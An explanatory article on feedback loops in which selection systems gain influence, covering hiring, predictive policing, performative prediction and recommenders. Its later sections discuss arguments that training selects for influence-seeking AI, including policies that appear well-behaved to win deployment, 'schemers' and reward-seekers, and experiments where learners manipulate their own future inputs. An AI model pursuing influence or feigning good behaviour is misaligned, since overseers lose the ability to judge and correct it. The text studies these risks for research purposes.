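# Self-reinforcing feedback loops in selection systems that increase their own influence

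## What a self-reinforcing selection loop is

In a self-reinforcing selection loop, a procedure for choosing people or inputs gains influence through its own choices. For example, a company's software screens job applicants, and the people hired that way later decide how much of the hiring to leave to the software. Similarly, a club elects new members, who then vote in the next election. The same can in principle happen when software ranks what people read, picks the data for training its successor, or affects which users stay with a service. Evolutionary theory, control engineering and research on fairness in automated decisions have each studied some part of this, often using the same words to mean different things.

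### Terms and links

A *selection system* is any procedure, automated or human, that determines which people or inputs pass. Price (1995), in *The Nature of Selection*, left preference and decision-making out of his definition of selection so that it would cover a person picking out apples, natural selection among fowl and crystals growing in a solution. On his account, selection occurs when the amounts that come through are "non-randomly related" to some property of the things in the original set, so a lottery does not count.

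The *selection tilt* of a system is the degree to which it selects one kind of person or input more readily than another. The tilt can be unintended, and it may even correlate with merit. One example relevant to hiring is self-preference, a language model's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text by others.

*Influence* covers the share of decisions a system takes, the weight its output carries in each, and the chance that people will keep or copy the system. It is easy to confuse with a firm's power to change the people who use its algorithmic system, which *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposed a way to measure. *Performative Prediction* (2023) applies this measure to how much a platform can alter traffic by changing its forecasts. The measure does not show whether drivers' changed habits bring the platform more decisions the next year.

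A self-reinforcing selection loop, or *influence loop* for short, needs three links: the system passes some kinds of people or inputs more readily than others, this changes the population, and the changed population gives the system more influence than it had before. A *return path* is the route by which those selected change the system's later influence, such as a vote on renewing it, a budget, or a manager's choice to use it again.

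The population can change because different people arrive or because the people already in it change. As an example of the second, *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that a user's next request to an AI assistant may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies. In that case, repeated use is weak evidence that the user has a settled preference for the assistant.

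The last term is *gain*, which is how much of a small initial change comes back after one turn of the loop. With a gain of 0.5, a one-point change adds half a point, then a quarter, and so on, and the total levels off at two points. With a gain above 1, each addition is larger than the one before, and the change grows until something else stops it.

### A firm that hires with a screening tool

In this hypothetical example, a firm replaces 20% of its staff each year, and those who leave are a representative sample of the whole staff. Half the applicants are supporters, meaning they favour the firm's screening tool. The tool is 1.5 times as likely to select a supporter as any other applicant, so supporters make up 60% of new hires.

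An equation in Price's paper gives the same result. Selection changes the average of a property by the covariance between that property and success in being selected, divided by average success. If supporters score 1 and everyone else scores 0, with relative success of 1.5 and 1, the covariance is 0.125 and average success is 1.25. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.1, which is the ten-point rise from 50% of applicants to 60% of hires.

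Let s be the supporters' share of staff this year, s′ their share next year, and h their share of the new hires. In every version of the example

s′ = 0.8s + 0.2h

and supporters start at 50% of staff. The versions differ in h and in who decides what happens to the tool.

In case (a) the tool does all the hiring, the applicant pool stays half and half, and outsiders decide whether to keep the tool. Then h is always 0.6, and

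s′ = 0.8s + 0.12.

Supporters' share of the staff rises from 50% to 52%, then 53.6%, and levels off at 60%, with the gap to 60% shrinking by a fifth each year. The tool has raised their share, but there is no feedback loop because supporters have no say over the tool.

Case (b) supplies one. The tool's share of hiring now equals the supporters' share of staff, perhaps because each manager chooses whether to use it, and the remaining hiring is neutral. So h = 0.6s + 0.5(1 − s), which simplifies to 0.5 + 0.1s, and

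s′ = 0.82s + 0.10.

The loop is complete, since more supporters lead to more hiring by the tool, which leads to more supporters. Yet their share levels off at about 55.6% because the gain is only 0.1, meaning that ten extra supporters in every hundred staff add one supporter to every hundred hires. If the tool's share of hiring had stayed at its initial half, supporters would have levelled off at 55%, so closing the loop added only about 0.6 percentage points. A large change in the staff is therefore poor evidence of a loop, as supporters reached a higher share in case (a), which had no loop, because the tool did all the hiring from the start.

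In case (c) the tool again does all the hiring, but applicants mirror the staff, as they might if staff recruited their friends, and the staff vote on renewing the tool. So long as the tool stays, h = 1.5s/(1 + 0.5s), and

s′ = 0.8s + 0.3s/(1 + 0.5s).

The share of supporters tends toward 100%, because the odds that a new hire is a supporter are always one and a half times the odds among existing staff. Any mixed staff therefore hires a larger share of supporters than it already has. The gain is close to 1.5 when supporters are rare and falls to about two thirds as they approach 100%, because hardly any non-supporters are left to replace.

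| Supporters' share of staff | Case (a) | Case (b) | Case (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After 1 year | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| After 2 years | 53.6% | 51.8% | 54.0% |
| After 10 years | 58.9% | 54.8% | 68.5% |
| After 20 years | 59.9% | 55.5% | 82.1% |
| In the long run | 60% | 55.6% | 100% |

Cases (a) and (c) use the same tool with the same tilt, and after one year nobody could tell them apart by counting supporters. Whether the tilt leads to a runaway loop depends on the return path and the gain, neither of which is a property of the tool by itself.

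Case (c) differs from case (a) in two ways. The applicant pool mirrors the staff, which drives the share of supporters towards 100%, and the vote turns that share into influence. Without the vote, supporters would still take over the staff, but this would not increase the tool's influence. With the vote but a fixed applicant pool, the share of supporters would stop at 60%. That is enough to win every majority vote, so a tool can secure its place without runaway growth in its support.

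The outcome also depends on when the first vote happens. Suppose supporters in case (c) start at 40%. After one year they hold 42%, so the firm drops the tool if it votes then. If a five-year contract delays the vote, supporters hold just over half by the time it happens, and the firm keeps the tool.

### Positive and negative feedback

Engineers call feedback positive when it amplifies a change and negative when it reduces one. Neither word means good or bad in this sense, though *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) points out that some writers use "negative" to mean harmful.

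Early cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, dealt mostly with negative feedback, such as a thermostat's. Maruyama (1963), in *The Second Cybernetics*, asked for equal attention to processes that amplify a small or accidental deviation. He imagined a uniform plain on which one farmer happens to settle. Others follow, a tool shop opens, then a food stand, and in time there is a city. A historian looking for the spot's geographical advantage would find none, because the plain was uniform. Similarly, a selection system may have come to dominate its field because it was better than its rivals or only because it started earlier.

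Positive feedback does not always run away, however. Pagan and colleagues write that it guarantees instability only in linear systems, where effects are proportional to causes, and that saturation can stabilise it in other systems. Case (c) fits the claim about saturation. The claim about linear systems needs qualifying, because case (b) is linear and has positive feedback but still settles, since its gain is below 1. They also advise asking whether the system converges, and to what state, before arguing over the sign of the feedback, and this advice still holds.

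In human groups, much depends on the rules. In *Dynamics of Evolving Social Groups*, Alon, Feldman and colleagues (2016) analysed clubs whose members vote on who joins. Each member has an opinion between 0 and 1. At each step, two candidates with random opinions come forward, and every member votes for the one whose opinion is closer to their own. Anyone admitted votes from the next step on, so each admission changes the electorate.

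Under majority rule, the candidate closer to the median member wins. If the median is left of centre, candidates to its right win slightly more often and pull it back. This negative feedback leaves the club spread around the middle, whatever its founders' views. If admission requires unanimity, members can all agree only when both candidates are near the same extreme, and as the club grows it admits only people closer and closer to the two extremes.

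Members of both clubs favour people like themselves to the same degree. In a further variant, a founder at 1 has a veto, so only the candidate nearer to the founder can enter. If admission also needs the support of more than half the group, the club eventually admits only candidates close to 0, even though the veto favours candidates nearer to 1.

### Gaining influence and gaining confirming data

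In many well-known feedback loops in automated decisions, the system's choices shape the data it later learns from, which makes its predictions look better and better supported. These loops lack the last step, in which someone gives the system more to decide.

Predictive policing is the standard example. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models software that sends one officer each day to one of two neighbourhoods. The software counts the crimes recorded in each neighbourhood and chooses between them at random, with probabilities proportional to the counts. The officer's visit may add a crime to that neighbourhood's count, while the other count stays the same because no officer was there to record crimes.

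If crime is equally common in both places, the long-run split of patrols is random, with odds that depend on the starting counts, and the software never detects that the two places are alike. If patrols find crime on 10% of visits to one place and 11% of visits to the other, the software ends up sending practically every patrol to the second. Choosing each destination by a fair coin toss would break the loop, and the records would then show the true rates.

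Crimes that residents report also help, because they are recorded wherever the officer is. If residents report crimes at the true rates, and reported and discovered crimes carry equal weight, the 10% neighbourhood gets about 46.4% of patrols under Ensign and colleagues' formula, compared with the 47.6% that its share of crime warrants.

The software's influence does not change during this process. It chooses the officer's destination on the thousandth day just as it did on the first. An influence loop would require someone to act on the confirming data. For example, a police chief might take the match between forecasts and arrests as proof of accuracy and extend the software to other districts. That seems plausible, but the model does not include it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls loops self-fulfilling when a model's decisions confirm its predictions, and self-negating when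 people react so as to prevent the predicted outcome. A self-fulfilling loop could contribute to a return path by leading people to trust the system without good reason, but it is not a return path itself.

Pagan and colleagues classify feedback loops by what the decision changes: who is judged, what those people are like, what the system measures about them, their outcomes, or the data that train the model. They have no separate category for loops that change a system's own share of decisions or its chances of being renewed. The closest category to an influence loop is the sampling feedback loop, in which decisions change who takes part. For instance, speakers with a foreign accent stop using a voice assistant that misunderstands them, and the assistant then learns only from the native speakers who remain.

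They also simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size, one of which was more interested in a certain item. Users left if they got no recommendation, and each newcomer's chance of belonging to a group equalled that group's current share of users. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had shrunk from 504 users to 89. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern and stresses that it can arise without an initial imbalance.

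The newcomers resemble the existing users here, as applicants resemble staff in case (c). But the recommender makes decisions for 1,000 users at both the start and the end. This case therefore has the population link but not the influence link, unless the platform's owners see that the remaining users are contented and decide to rely on the recommender more.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulates people who choose an item from a recommender's list with a set probability, the adoption rate, and otherwise choose for themselves. The adoption rate is the recommender's share of decisions. To add the missing link and create an influence loop, this rate would have to rise with the effects of earlier recommendations, much as the tool's share of hiring rises with the number of supporters in case (b).

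Researchers disagree about what these loops are. One view is that feedback alone explains them, without any agency, meaning the choice of behaviour for its expected effects. Another is that selection produces systems that seek influence, and *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what training rewards, counts influence-seekers among the kinds of AI that selection favours most. Much fairness research treats the loops as a form of bias, in which decisions depart systematically from a stated standard such as accuracy or equal treatment. A fourth view is that the power gained belongs to people and organisations, much as Hardt and colleagues attribute performative power to the firm and not to its algorithm.

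## The view that feedback alone is enough

Many researchers explain these loops by their dynamics, the way each state of a process leads to the next, without mentioning goals. Their best argument is that drawing coloured balls from a jar can reproduce the pattern. If assigning police patrols by random draws can end with every patrol going to one neighbourhood, then software producing the same result is not yet a reason to think it was aiming for it.

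### Predictive policing as an urn

Ensign and colleagues model policing as an urn of red and black balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, red for neighbourhood A and black for neighbourhood B. Each day, the colour of a randomly drawn ball decides where the officer goes. The ball then goes back into the urn, along with a new one of the same colour if the officer finds a crime. A new red ball can therefore enter the urn only after a red one is drawn.

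Suppose first that crime is equally common in both places. If 60% of the balls are red, A gets, on average, 60% of the patrols and 60% of the new balls, so its expected share stays at 60%. The gain is exactly 1, which means that an accidental lead neither shrinks nor grows on average. With one ball of each colour at the start, the first recorded crime shifts the odds to two to one in favour of the place where it was recorded, and A's long-run share of patrols is equally likely to be any figure from 0% to 100%.

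Chance matters less when the urn starts with many balls. The long-run share follows a beta distribution with the starting counts as its two parameters. Ensign and colleagues used records from Oakland in which the two busiest areas had 609 and 379 incidents. Even if the true rates there were equal, the first area's share in an urn with those starting counts would very probably settle between 58% and 65%. The old records would permanently set the split, regardless of how they were produced.

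In the unequal case, with crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the odds that the next new ball is black are 1.1 times the odds already in the urn. The arithmetic is the same as in case (c) of the hiring example, with 1.1 in place of 1.5. From an even start, 52.4% of new balls are black. This raises the black share of the urn, which then raises the black share of the next batch. The share stops changing only at 0% or 100%, and any black balls in the urn push it away from 0%, so in the long run B gets all the patrols.

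That long run can take thousands of years, however. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour and keeps them all, the red balls must multiply about a thousandfold before B gets even two thirds of the patrols, which would take one officer nearly 8,000 years. The shift is faster if old records expire. The odds in B's favour then rise by about a tenth each time the stock of records turns over, and B reaches two thirds after about seven turnovers. Software that trains only on recent data is therefore more exposed to the runaway than software that keeps everything.

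Ensign and colleagues included forgetting in their Oakland simulations by giving each ball in the urn a 1% chance of disappearing per round. For the true rates, they used estimates of 3.69 daily drug-use incidents in the first area and 2.82 in the second. Over 1,000 simulated days, the simulation converged on sending every patrol to the first area, although the true rates would warrant sending 56.7% of patrols there.

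### Why discarding records works

The correction discards crime records from each area in proportion to how often the area is patrolled. When an officer finds a crime, the software draws a second ball from the urn and adds a ball for that crime only if the two drawn balls differ in colour.

Say that A gets 90 of every 100 patrols and the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to either place. That makes nine recorded crimes in A and one in B. The second draw keeps a tenth of A's records and nine tenths of B's, which comes to 0.9 of a record each. More generally, if x is the red share of the urn and λ stands for the crime rate, then in any one round

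chance of a new red ball = x · λ(A) · (1 − x)

chance of a new black ball = (1 − x) · λ(B) · x

Both lines contain x(1 − x), so new balls arrive in the ratio of the two crime rates whatever mix of balls the urn holds. But the rule discards most of the data, keeping fewer than two of the ten records in this example. Survey statisticians avoid this loss by keeping every response and giving less weight to people who were more likely to enter the sample, and the same weighting would work here. Crimes that residents report don't depend on patrols, so they don't need to be filtered this way.

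The same filter worked on PredPol, a commercial product that treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes with aftershocks. Ensign and colleagues ran a version of PredPol 300 times, each for a simulated year, training it each day on the previous 180 days. The split of patrols varied widely from run to run without the filter, but with it the split fluctuated noisily around the correct one.

This is better support for the dynamical view than the urn itself. Both sets of runs used the same program with the same objective and differed only in the records fed into it, so the objective can't explain the difference in results. But the correction relies on officers finding crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they record more offences per visit in one neighbourhood because they search people there more often, the filter does not remove that distortion, and Ensign and colleagues accept that their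 solution might then fail.

### Retraining on data the model has changed

In the urn model, patrols change the records but not the neighbourhoods themselves. *Performative Prediction*, a 2020 paper by Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (the 2023 overview shares its main title), is about predictions that change the world they describe. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

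Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the distribution depend on the deployed model, so deploying a model with parameters θ produces data with distribution D(θ). "The best model" can then mean two different things.

A *stable point* is a model that has the lowest error on the data its own deployment produces. Retraining on those data returns the same model. An *optimal point* is the model with the lowest error when each candidate faces the data that it would itself produce. With ℓ for the error on a data point Z, the definitions are

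θ(stable) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over data from D(θ(stable))

θ(optimal) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over data from D(θ)

The data stay put in the first line while the candidates vary, and in the second line they move with the candidate.

The paper illustrates the gap with a biased coin. For a numerical example, suppose there are two kinds of people, with x equal to +1 or −1. The model predicts success with probability ½ + θx, and the true probability is ½ + 0.2x + 0.2θx, where the last term is the prediction's effect on the outcome. With θ at 0, people with x = +1 succeed 70% of the time. Repeated retraining moves θ to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and on towards 0.25. It settles there because the model's prediction for this group, 75%, matches their actual success rate.

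The optimal θ, however, is one third. That model predicts an 83.3% chance of success for the first kind, but only 76.7% of them succeed. Although its predictions are too extreme, its mean squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.1875 at the stable point. The error is lower because the model pushes outcomes closer to certainty, and near-certain outcomes are easier to predict.

This gap matters a good deal for a view that does without goals. Plain retraining reaches 0.25 without accounting for the model's effect on people. To reach one third, someone or something has to account for that effect, and Hardt and colleagues list randomised experiments, A/B tests (which compare two versions on live users) and explicit modelling of the population's response as ways to do so. Feedback alone explains the stable point, but it does not explain recommenders that learn to change their users. People who think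 selection produces influence-seeking systems rely on that case.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove when repeated retraining settles. Their condition is

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. A one-unit change in the model's parameters shifts the data distribution by at most ε, measured by the work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. γ is the least curvature of the error, so a larger γ means that one model stands out more clearly as best. β limits how quickly the slope of the error can change as the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ. This is an upper bound on the gain, and the condition keeps it below 1. In the coin example the gain is 0.2, so each correction was a fifth of the one before.

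If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. For example, if an event happens only when its forecast probability is below one half, retraining alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever. For each of its assumptions, the paper constructs an example in which retraining fails without it, but the lack of a guarantee does not mean that every such loop runs away. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, states the limit in this weaker form.

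Recent theory has moved towards mixtures of models. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) starts from the finding that a stable mixture exists however the data respond. In the forecasting example, a forecaster could choose at random each day between exactly one half and slightly less. The event would then happen on about half of the days, and no single forecast would do noticeably better on those data. So even very strong feedback need not force an operator to keep changing its model in response to that model's effects.

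A feedback loop that settles down can still be harmful. The stable model in the coin example is accurate only because people have changed to match it. A bank in the same position would see well-calibrated forecasts and have no reason to look further.

### How far a system can move people

Performative power, the measure proposed by Hardt and colleagues, puts a number on that movement. Take everyone who deals with a firm, and for each action open to the firm, work out how much their data would change on average. Performative power is the largest of these averages:

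P = the maximum, over actions f, of the average over people u of the expected distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

where z(u) is a person's current data and z_f(u) is what the data would be under action f. Suppose a video site could adopt any of three ranking rules, which would change viewers' weekly time on some genre by an average of 5, 12 and 30 minutes. Its performative power over that viewing time is 30 minutes. Nobody needs to know whether the firm wants the change, and nobody has to define the market.

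Hardt and colleagues also show that when a firm has little performative power, it gains little by anticipating how it will steer people and may as well learn from past data. In their market model, a monopoly can have a lot of this power, and more if it can tailor decisions to individuals, while two firms offering perfect substitutes can end up with none.

A system with no performative power over the relevant behaviour cannot build support by changing the people it deals with. It can still build support by replacing them, because performative power is defined for a fixed set of people. The hiring tool in the earlier example did this without changing anyone's mind. Competition can therefore weaken an influence loop, because people who can leave are harder to steer. It can also strengthen the loop if the dissatisfied leave first, since those who remain are the ones who like the system.

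### Which kinds of loop can raise influence

The classification by Pagan and colleagues helps separate these cases. They checked it against 27 papers on feedback in automated decisions. The last column below is an addition to their scheme.

| Type of loop | What the decision changes | Example | Route to more influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward or stays | Members of a group that a college often rejects stop applying | Direct, if those who remain help decide the system's future |
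| Individual | What people are like | News recommendations shift readers' opinions | Direct, if people come to favour the system or rely on it |
| Feature | What the system measures about people | Time spent on a video depends on what the site recommended | Only by making the system look accurate |
| Outcome | What happens to people | A high interest rate leads to a default | Only by making the system look accurate |
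| ML model | The data for training the model | A lender sees repayment only from people who got loans | Only by making the system look accurate |

Sampling and individual loops change the people who may later vote on a system, pay for it or use it. The other three loops don't change those people's attitudes to the system, so by themselves they distort data without increasing the system's influence. An outcome loop can still do real harm to a borrower. The policing urn is an ML model loop, so it can become an influence loop only if a police chief trusts the system, as in the earlier example.

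Several feedback loops often operate at once. A lending decision can change an applicant's finances, credit score, chance of repaying and willingness to apply again, as well as the lender's training data. Pagan and colleagues also identify "adversarial" loops, in which people respond strategically, as when students prepare for an admissions test without becoming better qualified. In that case the students do the planning, and the college's scoring rule can stay as simple as before.

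A recommender can polarise its users even when nobody has written polarisation into its objective. In one such simulation by Pagan and colleagues, the platform recommends an item to users whose predicted interest exceeds one half, and every decision pulls a user's real interest towards what the platform showed or withheld. Interested users become more interested and the others less so, until the population settles into two separate camps.

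*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) reports a related result from a less artificial simulation, in which an online shop periodically retrains its recommender on what customers buy. With most of the recommenders it covers, the loop concentrates purchases on a small set of items. However, the loop does not increase the recommender's own influence.

### Evidence from outside simulations

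Nearly all of this evidence comes from models built to contain a loop. Even the experiments in *Performative Prediction* combine real credit records with an assumed rule for how applicants respond. A sceptic can fairly reply that such work shows the effects of feedback but not how much feedback exists in practice. Platforms restrict experiments and outsiders can observe only short periods, which *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* gives as reasons for using simulation. Two field studies do examine real loops, and they reach different conclusions.

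The first is an experiment on the social network X that Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran without the company's cooperation and reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active US users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of the accounts they followed, and paid them to stay on their assigned feed for about seven weeks. The main sample has 4,965 people.

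Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm changed users' behavior. About 82% of those who switched used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also more likely to follow a conservative account (11.7% against 8.0%). These choices carried over into their chronological feeds, which the algorithm does not rank. The share of posts from conservative accounts in those feeds was 9 percentage points higher, an increase of 60%. This last comparison relies on the small group who installed a browser extension, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

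Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. People kept following the accounts they had picked up, and their political attitudes did not move back. A dynamical account would predict this, because the list of followed accounts preserves the effect of earlier recommendations after the algorithm is removed, much as the urn preserves the effect of earlier patrols. Gauthier and colleagues point out that the result could also arise because people who had chosen the chronological feed differ in unmeasured ways from those who had kept the default. Random assignment took place within each group, so it cannot rule this out.

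The experiment comes closer to an influence loop than any of the simulations, since a person who keeps using X gives its algorithm more posts to rank. But it covers roughly one cycle of the loop, on one platform, in one summer. Because participants were paid to stay on their assigned feed, the experiment also does not show whether people new to the algorithm would have chosen to keep it.

The second study measures the strength of a loop step by step, and finds it weaker than many people feared. Zillow, an American property website, publishes an automatic estimate of a home's value, called the Zestimate. Sellers look at it when setting a price, and Zillow uses listing and sale prices to update its estimates for that home and similar ones. Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, studied homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh. They used three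 occasions in 2019 when Zillow changed its algorithm and the estimates jumped to separate the effect of the estimates from that of the homes' real value.

A 1% higher Zillow estimate before listing raised the asking price by 0.733%. For a given asking price, a 1% higher estimate also raised the sale price by 0.081%. Because both effects are below 1% and Zillow averages over similar homes, errors shrink with each pass through the loop. In simulations with these figures, disturbances soon faded. Price changes during the pandemic were consistent with this. After the US declared a national emergency in March 2020, prices jumped in some ZIP codes and dropped in others for no lasting reason, and the gaps closed within months.

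Fu and colleagues conclude that the loop exists but does not spread errors for long. This is good evidence against the idea that every closed loop must run away, but weaker evidence about a permanent bias. If the gain of the whole loop is 0.733, which is probably too high given the averaging, a single 1% error would shrink to about 0.2% after five turns. But an algorithm that added a new 1% error in the same direction at every turn would eventually push estimates up by about 3.7%.

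The study also treats the weight that sellers give to the estimate as a fixed average. An influence loop would need that weight to grow. This could happen if sellers noticed that homes tend to sell near their estimates, took this as proof of accuracy, and relied more on the next estimate. Measuring the 0.733 again some years later would show whether the weight had grown.

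## The view that selection produces systems that seek influence

Explanations that rely on feedback alone start with a system already in use and don't cover how it came to be used. Developers usually try many versions of a system and keep whichever scores best. Some researchers think this search will tend to find versions that act to expand their own influence, because it may eventually find one that is good at getting itself selected.

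### Christiano's argument

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, begins with patterns that try to spread their own influence, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Once such a pattern appears, it tends to grow until competition or a deliberate effort holds it back. He then argues that machine learning could produce patterns of this kind:

1. Training tries out a huge number of policies, meaning rules for turning what a system observes into what it does, and keeps those that score well.
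2. If progress continues, some of these policies will understand the world well enough to adapt their behaviour to a goal.
3. Any such policy that seeks influence will also score well, because developers deploy policies that score well, and deployment brings influence.
4. Once influence-seeking policies have survived training, they are hard to select against. If developers give more influence to systems that seem well-behaved, seeming well-behaved becomes the best way to gain influence.

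Christiano compares efforts to suppress policies that seek influence to immune systems, which work only while they have some advantage in knowledge over what they fight. If AI systems become more sophisticated than people, these efforts will have to be automated too, and the same selection pressure will then act on them. His argument doesn't depend on a particular training method, since engineers who improve an automated company by trial and error would be running the same kind of search.

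Early on, influence-seeking would look like good service. One of his examples is a system that makes reasonable policy recommendations so that more people will consult it. Someone who judged each recommendation separately would find nothing wrong.

Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers rather than policies that simply do what developers wanted. One reason to worry is that influence is useful for many different goals, while the intended goal is a narrow target. One reason for reassurance is that training modifies policies gradually, so a policy may already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. He doubts this protection would last, because for a sophisticated policy with an imperfect grasp of its goal, a little more influence-seeking could raise the score as much as a slightly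 better grasp would. Overall, he finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible but less likely that it would appear almost every time despite a serious effort to prevent it.

### Why equal scores are not enough

Step 3 has a gap. As Price's equation implies, a trait spreads only if those who have it do better than the rest, and step 3 shows only that influence-seekers would do well. Suppose 1% of candidate policies seek influence. If they pass each round of selection at the same rate as the others, they will still be about 1% after 50 rounds. If they pass 1.1 times as often, they will be 54%. The argument therefore needs either a large share of influence-seekers at the start or a reason they would score higher than the others.

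Christiano's point that influence is useful for many goals is an argument that influence-seeking systems have a large starting share. But a commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* objects that such counting arguments are invalid unless they account for which policies neural networks tend to learn. This seems right. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but that is little evidence that a printer will print gibberish.

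The essay itself offers a reason for higher scores, which is that developers' scoring has flaws. If some of the tests for a coding system contain errors, a policy that aims to pass the tests will outscore one that aims to write correct code. The essay describes three kinds of motivation that could earn the highest possible score:

- *Fitness-seekers* pursue selection itself or something that directly leads to it, such as reward. Influence-seekers belong here.
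- *Schemers* have some later goal and want to be in use because that would help them achieve it.
- *Kludges* are patchworks of narrow habits that together earn a high score.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes this list as incomplete. Developers can't tell from a high score which kind of system they have, though other tests might show it. For example, they could credibly offer the system a high reward for harmful behaviour. A system that wants reward would accept, while one that wants influence would refuse, since accepting would lead the developers to retrain it.

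This essay uses "influence" more narrowly, to mean the degree to which a pattern inside an AI determines the AI's actions. A pattern can gain this kind of influence without anyone using the AI more. The prediction that a pattern that causes its own selection will have influence after release also needs testing, and *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* presents it as a hypothesis.

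Biology supports this view less than it may seem to. Hendrycks argues that natural selection will tend to make AIs selfish, deceptive and dominant. *The selfish machine* replies that cases of natural selection differ widely in how faithfully traits are copied and how smoothly fitness changes with small genetic changes. In AI development, copies of a trained model are exact, but a developer who trains each new model from scratch partly breaks the line of descent, so the old model's habits may not carry over to the new one.

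### Incentives that learners can miss

The first experiments on this question used much simpler systems than Christiano had in mind. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users to make them easier to predict. Changing the users is an example of auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a system's inputs caused by its own outputs. Such shifts can be welcome, as when a collision alarm leads drivers to avoid the crash it predicted.

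Krueger and colleagues distinguish three claims about an incentive:

- An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's score.
- It is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*.
- It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way.

If some types of user are easier to predict than others, a recommender has an incentive to drive away the less predictable ones. The incentive stays hidden if the training method never connects current recommendations with later users. Even if training reveals the incentive, the recommender may not pursue it, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which recommendations would drive those users away.

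*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes removing a system's incentive to influence people from hiding it. Designers can remove the incentive by limiting what the system can do to people or by penalising its influence on them, and can hide it by training the system as if its outputs had no effect on people. A hidden incentive remains, so a change in the training method can reveal it.

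### Two small tests

Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests" in which a learner can improve its results by changing its own future inputs, although its designers want it to ignore that option.

In the first test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. Predicting zero for both minimizes its expected error in the current round. However, if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the next round easier to predict. A learner fails the test to the extent that it makes this trade.

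The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point in the next round. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages −½. But the designers set this learner's objective to current reward only, so it should defect. Cooperating counts as failure because the learner gives up current reward to improve its future situation.

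Ordinary learners passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, an outer selection step that runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of learners from the top 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often failed, although neither their objective nor their own learning rule had changed. They also failed more often when selection was more frequent.

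Cooperation also appeared when selection took place after every round and used only that round's reward, so it does not depend on the outer step looking further ahead than the learners do. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example of five learners that all cooperate and score 0. One switches to defection, scores ½, and the outer step copies it over another learner. In the next round, the new copy also scores ½, because the learner it replaced had cooperated. The original defector now follows its own defection and scores −½. One round later, both defectors score −½ and the cooperators still score 0, so selection starts to favour cooperation again.

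This can happen without the outer step looking ahead, because it compares learners whose surroundings already reflect their own past behaviour, and so favours learners that have improved their surroundings. Krueger and colleagues tested the two explanations separately. With a different outer learner that maximised total reward over the interval, cooperation emerged only when the interval was longer than one round, as the look-ahead explanation predicts.

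They also found a failure with no outer step. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the reward of each action, cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. The learner usually repeated its last move, so most of its experience of cooperating came just after it had cooperated, when rewards are higher. This result required a contrived start, with one artificial memory of a bad defection and a first round that followed cooperation. Without that start, the learner always came to defect. Still, designing a learner to ignore the future does not guarantee that it will behave as if it does.

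### Swapping the surroundings

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*, which rotates learners through parallel copies of the environment, so that a learner that improves its surroundings soon leaves them to a competitor. A learner can still make such improvements, but they no longer give it an advantage over the others. Similarly, a firm with several offices could rotate screening tools between them, so that no tool's renewal depends on the people it selected.

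In both unit tests, swapping reduced failures to nearly the level seen in ordinary learners. It also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation. The main exception was a population of only ten learners with selection after every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

### A simulated news feed

In the third experiment, which is closer to a real product, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step one user arrives, a small neural network chooses the top article, and the user clicks on something. Showing a user an article always increases that type of user's interest in that type of article. How often users of that type return depends on how interested they were in the top article.

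Each run had 20 learners that all started with the same user population. With population-based training, the outer step copied the most accurate learners over the least accurate every ten steps. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with this step and 20 without it, using matching random seeds.

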